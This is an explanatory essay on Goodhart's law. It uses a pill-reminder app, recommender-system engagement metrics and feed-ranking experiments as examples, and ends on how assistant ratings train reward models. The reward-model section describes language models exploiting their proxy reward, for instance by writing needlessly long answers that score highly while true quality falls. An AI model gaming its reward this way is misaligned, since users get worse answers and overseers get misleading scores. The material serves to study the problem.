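Design B may also violate the assumption that error and value are independent. Repeated alerts may irritate people so much that they tap by reflex and stop reading the reminder. The designs that produce the most false ticks would then also do the least for pill-taking. Recommender systems can have the same problem when people click on impulse.

Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for low-value options. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the selected options falls towards the lowest possible level. They call this *strong* Goodhart, as opposed to *weak* Goodhart, where value only stays below its maximum. Surprisingly, making the error's tail lighter in their example makes value fall faster. They built the example to have these properties, so it proves that such a collapse is possible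 but doesn't show how common it is.

Even well-behaved errors can block progress if they depend on value. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, value *V* is normally distributed. Designs within one standard deviation of the average have noisy scores that are right on average, and all other designs have exact scores. The highest scorers come almost entirely from the noisy middle, so the best designs lose to mediocre ones whose scores were raised by noise. The paper gives the limiting value as 0. It should be 1, the top of the noisy range, but value still levels off at a modest level however many designs the team tries.

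### When measured work crowds out the rest

In the selection models, a team chooses among existing designs. Value can also fall because people or software shift effort from unmeasured things to measured ones.

Suppose the app team has one unit of effort. It spends *x* on whatever raises the completion rate, such as the timing of alerts and the layout of the button, and *y* = 1 − *x* on work the rate doesn't register, such as warning users about a double dose or helping them reorder pills before they run out. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, and users benefit from both:

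*V* = √*x* + √*y*

| Effort on measured work (*x*) | Effort on unmeasured work (*y*) | Value to users (*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.34 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The proxy rises at every step. Value rises until the effort is evenly split, returns to its starting level at *x* = 0.8, and then falls well below that level. The model includes no noise or cheating. A team that started at *x* = 0.2 would see both numbers improve for months and could reasonably conclude that its metric was good.

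The effect of a completion target depends on where a team starts. A team that had neglected its alerts gains at first, while a team that already split its effort evenly loses from the first day. Two companies could therefore adopt the same metric and accurately report opposite experiences.

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model an employee who divides attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They assume that the employee dislikes risk, that effort on one task can make effort on another harder, and that people will do some work without a bonus. A larger bonus for the measured task then draws attention away from the others. This helps explain why so many employers pay fixed wages, which had puzzled economists. In the model, a fixed wage can be the better choice even when good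 measures of output exist and employees respond strongly to incentives. This result depends on people doing some work without a bonus, because otherwise a fixed wage would get no work done.

By the same reasoning, a software team might sometimes serve its users better with no completion target than with an accurate one. This argument applies only if the unmeasured work competes with the measured work for time or attention. If better alert timing also reduces complaints, the team has more time to work on refill warnings, and both improve.

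#### How far value can fall

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extends the idea from employees to software. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the objective they give the software includes only some of them. The attributes compete for a limited resource. The software keeps changing the world to raise the measured attributes, and if this process settles, every unmeasured attribute ends at its minimum.

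Their main example is a recommender system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality until the other two reach zero, the total is at most about 14. The effort model above is a two-attribute version of this one, because an attribute that uses resources equal to its square grows as the square root of the effort spent on it.

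They also prove that losses can be unlimited, but only under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmeasured attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition fails in the effort model because unmeasured effort can't go below zero, so value never drops below 1. Whether a real product has such a floor is an empirical question. A user can delete an app she dislikes, which limits the harm it does to her, but she may then miss the pills it used to remind her about.

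*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports that Wang and Huang later proved, using a different argument, that an agent optimising a limited set of measured qualities must underinvest in those the evaluation leaves out. Their conclusion is similar to the earlier one, but underinvestment is a weaker claim than collapse. In the effort model, underinvestment begins as soon as *x* passes 0.5, but users remain better off than at the start until *x* passes 0.8.

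### Four kinds of failure in one reminder app

Manheim and Garrabrant sorted the failures behind Goodhart's law into four kinds, each of which could occur in the reminder app. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise them.

| Kind | What happens in the app | Effect of further optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Regressional**: the proxy differs from the goal by some noise | The winning design had a real effect and also a lucky test week. | Pill-taking improves, but by less than the score suggests. |
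| **Extremal**: the relationship changes at extreme values | A second alert helps people remember. A tenth only gets them to tap. | Pill-taking improves, then stalls or gets worse. |
| **Causal**: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other | Organised people tick promptly and also take their pills. A one-tap button gets everyone to tick promptly and makes nobody more organised. | Ticks rise and pill-taking stays the same. |
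| **Adversarial**: someone with a different aim manipulates the proxy | An insurer offers a discount for a high completion rate, and some users tap "done" on everything before breakfast. | The record gets worse as the discount grows. |

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional failure is the easiest to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". In the selection model, that means halving each design's score to estimate its true value. This corrects the forecast, but it can change which design wins only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a design that 50 people tried should lose more of its score than one that 50,000 people tried.

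Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the team's past data come from the ordinary range. A year of records from an app that sends one or two alerts contains no evidence about what happens when it sends ten. Causal failure can be just as hard to see in past data, because the correlation between ticking off reminders promptly and taking pills is real. The team could detect it with an experiment that changes how people tick off reminders and separately measures whether they take their pills.

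These kinds of failure often occur together. Design B has a causal failure, from the button, and possibly an extremal one, from the repeated alerts. Some of its margin over A could also be luck. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they need different remedies. Testing with more users would reduce the effect of luck but would not remove the 14 extra false completions, and ending the insurer's discount would not reduce the repeated alerts.

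### Reward models and the curve that turns down

The best-known measurements of what happens as a proxy is optimised more strongly come from language models. Developers often train these models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy for the preferences people would state if asked.

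Asking people about every answer is expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to serve as proxies. They could then measure both the proxy score and the "true" score as often as they liked.

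They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, which is the selection model in practice, the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the program changes the language model itself, step by step. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

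To put pressure on a scale, they measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000. The gold score *R* followed these curves:

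best-of-n: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and *β* how strongly it bends down. They fitted both to the data, and the values differ between the two methods. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still held. This is much better evidence than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

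The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at twice that distance. Distance grows very slowly with *n*, so the curve also falls slowly as *n* increases. If the peak came at 100 answers, the formula implies that it would take about five million answers to lose the whole gain. Choosing from a list of answers applies fairly mild optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, although it also has to move the model further to get the same improvement.

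Larger reward models and more training data raised gold scores and reduced their decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one, which surprised the researchers. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original version worked much like stopping early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original, though the researchers warned that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

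They used the four kinds of failure to interpret the curves. If only regressional failure were at work, the gold score would always rise with the proxy, as value does in the selection model. The gold score fell, so something else must also have been at work. They attributed most of the fall to extremal failure, in which the language model produces answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores as answers get longer. They had seen models write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure.

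#### Later work on the same curves

These experiments used GPT-3-era models and measured true quality by the score of another model, the gold model, rather than by people's opinions. The exact values of *α* and *β* are now mostly of historical interest. Because the proxy learned from the gold model, the two may also share mistakes that people would notice.

Two years later, Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 answers from a chat model. Most sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extremely high score but found only modest increases. The study covered just two models, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors.

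If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of value, the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments should have kept rising instead of falling. Kwa and colleagues think it most likely fell because the errors were not independent, since answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model may also be bad answers. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models could have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. If their preferred explanation is right, the decline has the same cause as the suspected harm from design B, where whatever produces the false ticks also makes the reminder worse.

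Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, doing this *k* times in reinforcement learning adds *βd* log *k* to the final gold score. It reduces the loss caused by moving towards outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, but not the loss caused by noise. An app team that rechecks whether ticked reminders reflect what users value after every major change should expect a similar benefit, though the versions it selects would still tend to be a little worse than their measured results suggest.

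### Whether to expect harm by default

Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the much stronger claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a strong Goodhart failure is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. They reason that nobody can write down everything people want, so the objective will always differ from the goal. To avoid strong failure, extreme errors must be rarer than extreme values of the goal. They think this condition is unlikely to hold because errors in a general-purpose system can grow in many directions that the objective leaves open. Since nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will cause failure, they conclude that developers need a principled limit on it.

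The first step is widely accepted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) also argues that perfect specification is routinely impossible and that designers should plan for some divergence. The step about tails is weaker. It relies on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who give a case in which the goal has an upper limit but the error doesn't, so extreme errors are far more common than extreme values of the goal. In that case, value rises and then levels off, so further optimisation is useless but harmless. Maier and colleagues themselves note that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions.

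There is also some confusion over the word "strong", which has two definitions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The example with errors of 1/*x*³ meets that definition, because average value falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as the required score rises from 10 to 30. The team should have stopped earlier, but average value never falls below the average for all designs, so the team ends up no worse off than if it had chosen at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" when value falls to its minimum, which means that the team should never have started optimising. An argument about rare and common errors supports the first kind of failure, but the second needs an additional reason to think that large errors go with low value.

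Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a reason to expect that optimising a proxy will widen the gap if the unmeasured attributes compete for the same resources, and Gao and colleagues observed an actual decline. These findings make a widening gap a serious possibility for systems that developers optimise very hard towards broad goals. They don't establish that it is the normal outcome, and they are even weaker evidence about a team that chooses among ten notification texts.

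Maier and colleagues are more convincing when they say that the breaking point can't be located in advance. However, they overstate the difficulty when they infer that, because there is no formula for the goal, we can't learn how it relates to the error. No app team could write a formula for good medication habits, but it could count the pills of 200 users. The team could use that count to find out whether its last change helped, but not to predict whether the next ten will.

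It is safer to assume by default that the gap will widen than that value will fall. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* describes this widening as the shared finding of the research on optimising proxies, and adds that it depends on the proxy, not on anyone's intentions. There are exceptions, such as design A. Claiming that value will fall requires evidence about the particular product.

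### When optimising the proxy is harmless

Optimisation is safest when the change doesn't affect people's habits of ticking off reminders, as with design A. Changing when a reminder arrives is less likely to produce false ticks than changing what people must do to silence it.

Noise in a metric is fairly harmless on its own. If the errors are independent of what users value and very large errors are rare, choosing the design with the highest score is a good way to find a better one. The team only needs to assume that the real improvement is smaller than the measured one.

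Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, when unmeasured attributes matter, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in value if the software holds those attributes fixed while it improves the measured ones. Holding them all fixed is hard when nobody has a full list of what matters, but a team can protect the attributes it knows about, for instance by rejecting any design that increases the number of alerts per day.

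The other result is that a small enough improvement in the proxy also improves value, provided the software wastes nothing and the proxy contains the attributes where a little more would benefit people most relative to the limited resource it uses. In the effort model, at *x* = 0.2, a little more measured work is worth twice as much as a little more unmeasured work, so a completion target helps. At *x* = 0.5 the two are worth the same, and the team should drop or change the target. The guarantee therefore depends on someone checking often enough to notice when that point arrives, and they can't detect it from the completion rate, which keeps rising afterwards.

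## Clicks and watch time in recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user, and in what order. Social media feeds, YouTube's home page and the suggestions in an online shop all use one. The system is meant to show people things worth their time. It can't record whether it has done so, so it records *engagement*, which covers clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. A poor proxy in a reminder app affects a few design decisions a year, but a recommender system uses its proxy to choose what each person sees next, hundreds of times a day.

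### How a feed scores a post

The software begins by gathering candidates, typically recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that people with similar histories liked. For each candidate, models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely she is to take each of several actions. Twitter's system estimated ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included reposting a tweet, replying to it, watching its video and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The software then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

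score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + *w*₃ × P(share) + …

Suppose two posts compete for the top of a feed. In one, a neighbour explains how to fix a slipping bicycle chain. In the other, a stranger insults everyone who cycles on the pavement. The models make these predictions for one user (all the figures are invented):

| Action | Repair guide | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 20% | 6% |
| Reply | 1% | 8% |
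| Share | 2% | 3% |
| Hide the post | 0.1% | 2% |

The order depends on the weights:

| Weights for like, reply, share, hide | Repair guide | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | **0.23** | 0.17 |
| 1, 10, 1, 0 | 0.32 | **0.89** |
| 1, 10, 1, −50 | **0.27** | −0.11 |

The insult moves ahead once a reply counts for about two likes, and drops back if the team penalises posts that people hide. The predictions are the same in all three rows and may all be accurate. The rows differ in the team's judgement of which behaviour shows that a post was worth seeing. With a weight of 10 on replies, a furious reply counts as ten times better evidence of value than a like.

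Teams often use A/B tests to choose the ranking weights that bring people back most often or keep them on the platform longest. This adds a second layer to the proxy, because these engagement measures determine the weights, and the weights determine which posts people see. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models how people's responses feed back into the ranking and connects ranking by popularity with misinformation and polarisation.

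### What YouTube and Facebook chose to count

YouTube at first recommended the videos that people were most likely to click. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a click counted even if the viewer left after ten seconds. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, which a misleading thumbnail can't produce by itself. But people can watch something for an hour and regret it, so YouTube later added surveys that asked viewers how satisfied they were with particular videos. Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained models to predict everyone else's answers, which are still a proxy for what viewers value.

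Facebook changed its weights in January 2018 to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Internal documents leaked in 2021 show that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. If every reply counted as substantial, the insult in the example would score 2.61 with those weights and the repair guide 0.60. Facebook's researchers warned colleagues that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it drew comments. The company later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

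The goal of the 2018 change was reasonable, and comments between friends are probably better evidence than likes that a post is worthwhile. But the weighting counted comments in a quarrel the same as comments in a conversation, and once publishers learned this, they posted more material that provoked quarrels. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the publishers' response added an adversarial failure to a causal one.

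Commercial pressure can also keep a company from correcting a proxy it knows to be poor. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that most platform revenue comes from advertising, so platforms earn more when people stay longer and see more ads. In March 2026 the BBC broadcast claims, summarised by Mint, from a dozen whistleblowers and insiders that Meta and TikTok had compromised safety to compete for engagement. A Meta engineer said he was told to allow more "borderline" content (harmful but legal posts) "because the stock price is down". Matt Motyl, a senior Meta researcher, said the company launched Instagram Reels in 2020 without adequate safeguards, and showed the BBC internal research that found more bullying, hate speech and incitement to violence on Reels than elsewhere on Instagram. Another former employee said Meta assigned 700 people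 to growing Reels while refusing safety teams two child-protection specialists.

A TikTok employee showed the BBC an internal dashboard and said that staff had to put politicians' complaints ahead of reports about posts that endangered children. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommendation engine until 2024, said he began to see borderline content more often as engineers refined the system each week.

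TikTok called the claims "fabricated" and said it doesn't put political content ahead of safety. Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, and pointed to its investment in safety and its accounts for teenagers.

The internal research that Motyl showed is stronger evidence than one engineer's memory of an instruction, but it is evidence only about how much harmful content was on Reels, not why it was there. Meta's denial also addresses only part of the criticism, because a ranking system can amplify harmful posts without anyone intending it, as a single weight does in the bicycle example.

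### When people watch more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) sets aside the profit motive and considers a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only how much they watch. The platform is like a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and can't tell whether the guest wants more or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

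In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user sees one item after another. While she is interested, each item has an average value *v* to her, judged by her *considered preference*, which is what she would endorse on reflection. For each item she watches, she gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she stays interested with probability *q*. Once she loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her, but she still gives up *W* for each one she watches. She may keep watching anyway, because after each item there is a probability *p*, called the content's *moreishness*, that she impulsively continues to the next one before she thinks about leaving. She also knows the average net value of a visit and stays away if it is negative.

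A visit then has two phases, one in which she is interested and one in which only impulse keeps her there. Adding them together gives:

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

expected items watched = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, four versions of a feed compare as follows.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items watched | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
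| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

In an A/B test of visit length, the second and third feeds would look identical because both lengthen the average visit by 60%, even though one raises the user's benefit by 60% and the other cuts it by 60%. If the team makes the feed even slightly more moreish than the last version in the table, the user quits altogether, so measured engagement would rise in test after test and then drop to zero without warning.

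Moreish content can benefit the user in this model. Suppose that items become more enjoyable as they become more moreish, so that *v* rises from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then grows with engagement until she watches roughly six items per visit, where it peaks at about 6.5. Beyond that point engagement is a bad guide to her benefit, which falls as visits lengthen and reaches zero at about 14 or 15 items, the longest visits she will tolerate.

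Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a ten-part instructional series where one short video would have done. They also prove that if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest benefit available.

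The remedy is to find out which kind of content a platform has. A team can survey people after their visits and check whether the changes that increase use also raise satisfaction. It can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. In the third feed, users would say they wanted five items and had watched eight, and the difference measures how moreish the feed is. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against minimising regretted time alone, because someone who never opens the app has no regretted time. Break reminders should help most where content is moreish and make little difference elsewhere.

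They also suggest checking whether longer visits leave people better off than shorter ones. If benefit rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very hard to stop consuming. This check can miss a large loss of value. In the third feed, longer visits are still better for the user than shorter ones, because a long visit usually means she stayed interested longer, yet the average visit has lost three-fifths of its value. To detect this, a team would have to compare satisfaction between versions of the feed as well as between visits.

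Some of the model's assumptions favour the platform. Users are assumed to know what a visit is worth and to be able to stay away, so on average they never lose by using the app. Someone who misjudges a visit's worth, or who opens the app by habit, could go on losing for years. The model is also built on the assumption that the reflective self is right in every conflict, which isn't always true. A person who scolds herself for watching silly videos after a hard day may have needed the rest.

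### When a click can't register how much people like something

Engagement can fail as a proxy for what users value even if users have no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose whatever is best for them. Even then, a click records that a user chose an item but not how much she liked it.

The platform recommends two items on each visit, and the user picks one or does something else. Popular items have the same moderate average value for everyone. Niche items delight a small share of users and mildly disappoint the rest, so their average value across all users is zero, the same as doing something else. If fans make up 1% of users, a niche item is worth 99 to each fan and −1 to everyone else. A random element also affects each choice, so people sometimes pick an item they would usually pass over.

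If popular items have a value of 1, a user who sees two of them clicks one about 84% of the time. For a fan of niche items, replacing both with niche items would raise that to nearly 100% and multiply the value she gets by about 50. The click rate can't rise above 100%, however much more value she gets. For anyone else, swapping one popular item for a niche one lowers the chance of a click to about 76%. Besbes and colleagues prove that, if fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing anyone a niche item, so it never learns who the fans are.

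Their remedy doesn't require the platform to measure value. It shows each new user one popular and one niche item, and switches to two popular items once her choices make it less likely than at the start that she is a fan. They calculated the effect on each measure, compared with always showing popular items, for platforms that care more or less about the future:

| Weight on the next visit relative to this one | Change in engagement | Change in users' benefit |
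|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A platform that plans ahead gives up almost no engagement because the experiment is short, and most users see a mixed pair only once or twice. Fans in this model prefer niche items so strongly that they almost always pick them, which means a user who doesn't pick one is very unlikely to be a fan.

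Nearly all of the 53% average gain goes to the fans, who are one in every hundred users. The other 99 gain nothing and lose a little on their first visit or two. The size of the gain also depends on the assumption that fans are more enthusiastic the rarer they are, which keeps the average value of niche items at zero. Real tastes are probably less extreme, and a platform would need longer to detect them.

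Besbes and colleagues addressed part of this in simulations with a wider range of tastes. They used a simpler policy that mixes the two types of item for a fixed number of visits and then shows whichever type the user chose more often. The platform doesn't need to know in advance how many users like niche items. When few users did, the policy again reduced engagement very little for a far-sighted platform and gave users much more benefit. The two goals conflicted only when such users were rare enough.

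The two models imply different corrections. A platform with Kleinberg's problem should show less of what people can't stop watching, while one with Besbes's problem should show more of what most people will ignore. Both are mathematical arguments that use no data from real users, so they show how a platform could go wrong by relying on engagement, but not how often this happens.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

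Milli and colleagues tested the proxy on a real platform in an audit published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any system. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

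Twitter's ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. A standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings, and a difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The selected tweets were also more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier too, and said that the selected tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

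The researchers had expected Twitter's selection to make readers happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a company that tests for return visits would end up with a pleasant feed. Readers reported slightly more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The ranking seems to have favoured posts that provoke strong feeling of any kind.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred Twitter's engagement-based selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological list for political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time with the engagement-based ranking, so time spent and stated preference both rose overall but moved in opposite directions for political tweets.

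Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because they had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A ranking that follows stated preferences could therefore please users while narrowing what they see. The researchers got better results when they broke ties between equally liked tweets by putting the less hostile one first.

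The audit studied the feed at one point in time, though people use it for years. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and rating 20 tweets in a survey differs from scrolling through a feed. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one may also understate the ranking's effect, since people who write tweets had years to learn which kinds Twitter promoted. The audit is good evidence of which tweets the ranking favoured, but weaker evidence of how those tweets affect people over time.

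### Experiments that re-ranked people's feeds

To learn how a ranking affects people, researchers have to change it and track the people who see the new version. They used to need a platform's cooperation to do this, but several groups now use a browser extension that intercepts the feed and reorders it before the page loads.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to change the X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 1,256 people during the summer before the 2024 US election. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, which made up about a tenth of what participants saw. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others for a week. *Science* published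 the results in 2025.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, and seeing more increased them, but the researchers found no effect on emotions afterwards. They also found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect on engagement was probably small.

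That last conclusion is less certain than the others. With fewer hostile posts, the repost rate was 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in the control group. With more of them, it was 1.07%, compared with 0.52%. These differences are proportionally large, and they are in the direction that would worry a platform, with less reposting when there were fewer hostile posts. They may be due to chance, but a week with about 1,250 people was not enough to rule out a real loss of engagement.

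A longer experiment, led by William Brady and published in *Nature*, used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the work. For eight weeks around the same election, 2,000 people each used one of three randomly assigned feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one made toxic posts and people who post constantly less prominent.

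Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. People who used it thought their network was more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share significantly more than the other groups. After the election, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. In this case, ranking by engagement made the content worse without clearly increasing users' own engagement. However, the engagement feed was the researchers' imitation of a commercial one, and a company with more data and years of tuning might have increased engagement more. Another limitation is that Bluesky's users lean to the left.

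#### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which had the least clear-cut results. It analysed data from 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer between September 2024 and February 2025, and compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, three of them chosen through a competition. The first promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and the second also demoted toxic ones. The third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, the fourth showed posts that defied political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable sources.

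Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Daily time on Facebook fell by about 22 seconds and on Reddit by 12, but time on X rose by 19. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing.

The increase in use on X is the most surprising result. If X's ranking had already maximised use, changing it should have reduced use. The ranking evidently hadn't done so, at least on computers, so X could have improved one social outcome without losing time on the site. The extension did not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so it is unclear whether total use also rose.

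The decline in reported experience suggests that a "healthier" feed isn't automatically better for its users. The decline came mainly from adding news and posts that defied stereotypes. News is often unpleasant, and both changes brought in posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations with no significant loss in reported experience.

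All of these effects are small, and three of the ten main outcomes were statistically significant. The reduction in polarisation was barely significant, although Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect. Of the roughly 17,000 people who installed the extension, 3,739 answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

Polarisation, time spent and reported experience are all defensible measures of a feed. The added news reduced polarisation but made reported experience worse, and deciding which matters more is a value judgement that an experiment can't settle.

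### What a feed loses without engagement data

WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* points out that clicks, likes and shares can indicate what is important to people, even though clickbait shows that a click isn't always an endorsement. If a user always replies to her sister's posts and scrolls past her employer's, the platform learns something about what she values without having to ask her. Few people answer surveys, so engagement is the only information available for most users and most posts.

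A chronological feed does not use clicks or watch time to rank posts. An account that posts forty times a day takes up forty times as much space as a friend who posts once, and someone who opens the app in the evening may miss a birth announcement posted that morning. The Twitter audit modestly supports ranking by engagement, since people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall.

The Australian government is moving ahead with a plan to make algorithmic ranking opt-in. In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) notes the platforms' usual objection that people claim to prefer a chronological feed but engagement always falls when they get one. He asks whether lower engagement would be such a bad thing.

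The platforms' evidence can't show whether users are better or worse off when engagement falls. In Kleinberg's model, engagement falls when a feed becomes less interesting, which hurts users, but also when it becomes less moreish (easier to stop scrolling), which helps them. The fall may also be temporary, as it was when Facebook sent people fewer notifications. Someone would have to ask Australians whether they miss what they no longer see to find out which case applies.

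Supporters of the plan may also expect too much from it. Stray and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on polarisation. They also describe a 2026 study that switched people on X between ranked and chronological feeds and found no effect either. The chronological feed on Bluesky did contain less outrage. Australians would probably see fewer angry posts and spend less time scrolling, but feel much the same about their political opponents.

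An opt-in rule would also give platforms new information. Turning ranking on in the settings is a more deliberate choice than continuing to scroll. These choices would still be an imperfect record of what people want, because many people never open the settings, and a platform that wanted more of them to switch could keep asking until they did.

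## User ratings of AI assistants

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can collect ratings from users, whereas a feed has to infer what people like from their behaviour. Users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and sometimes the assistant shows them two answers and lets them choose the better one. A rating is a more deliberate judgement than a click, but users usually give it soon after reading the answer, before many of the consequences that make advice good or bad have happened.

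### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

Developers use the ratings to train a reward model. It can learn from thumbs in the same way that the reminder app's model learned from taps. For pairs of answers, the usual reward model gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that

P(user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%. Developers then use the scores as the reward when they train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

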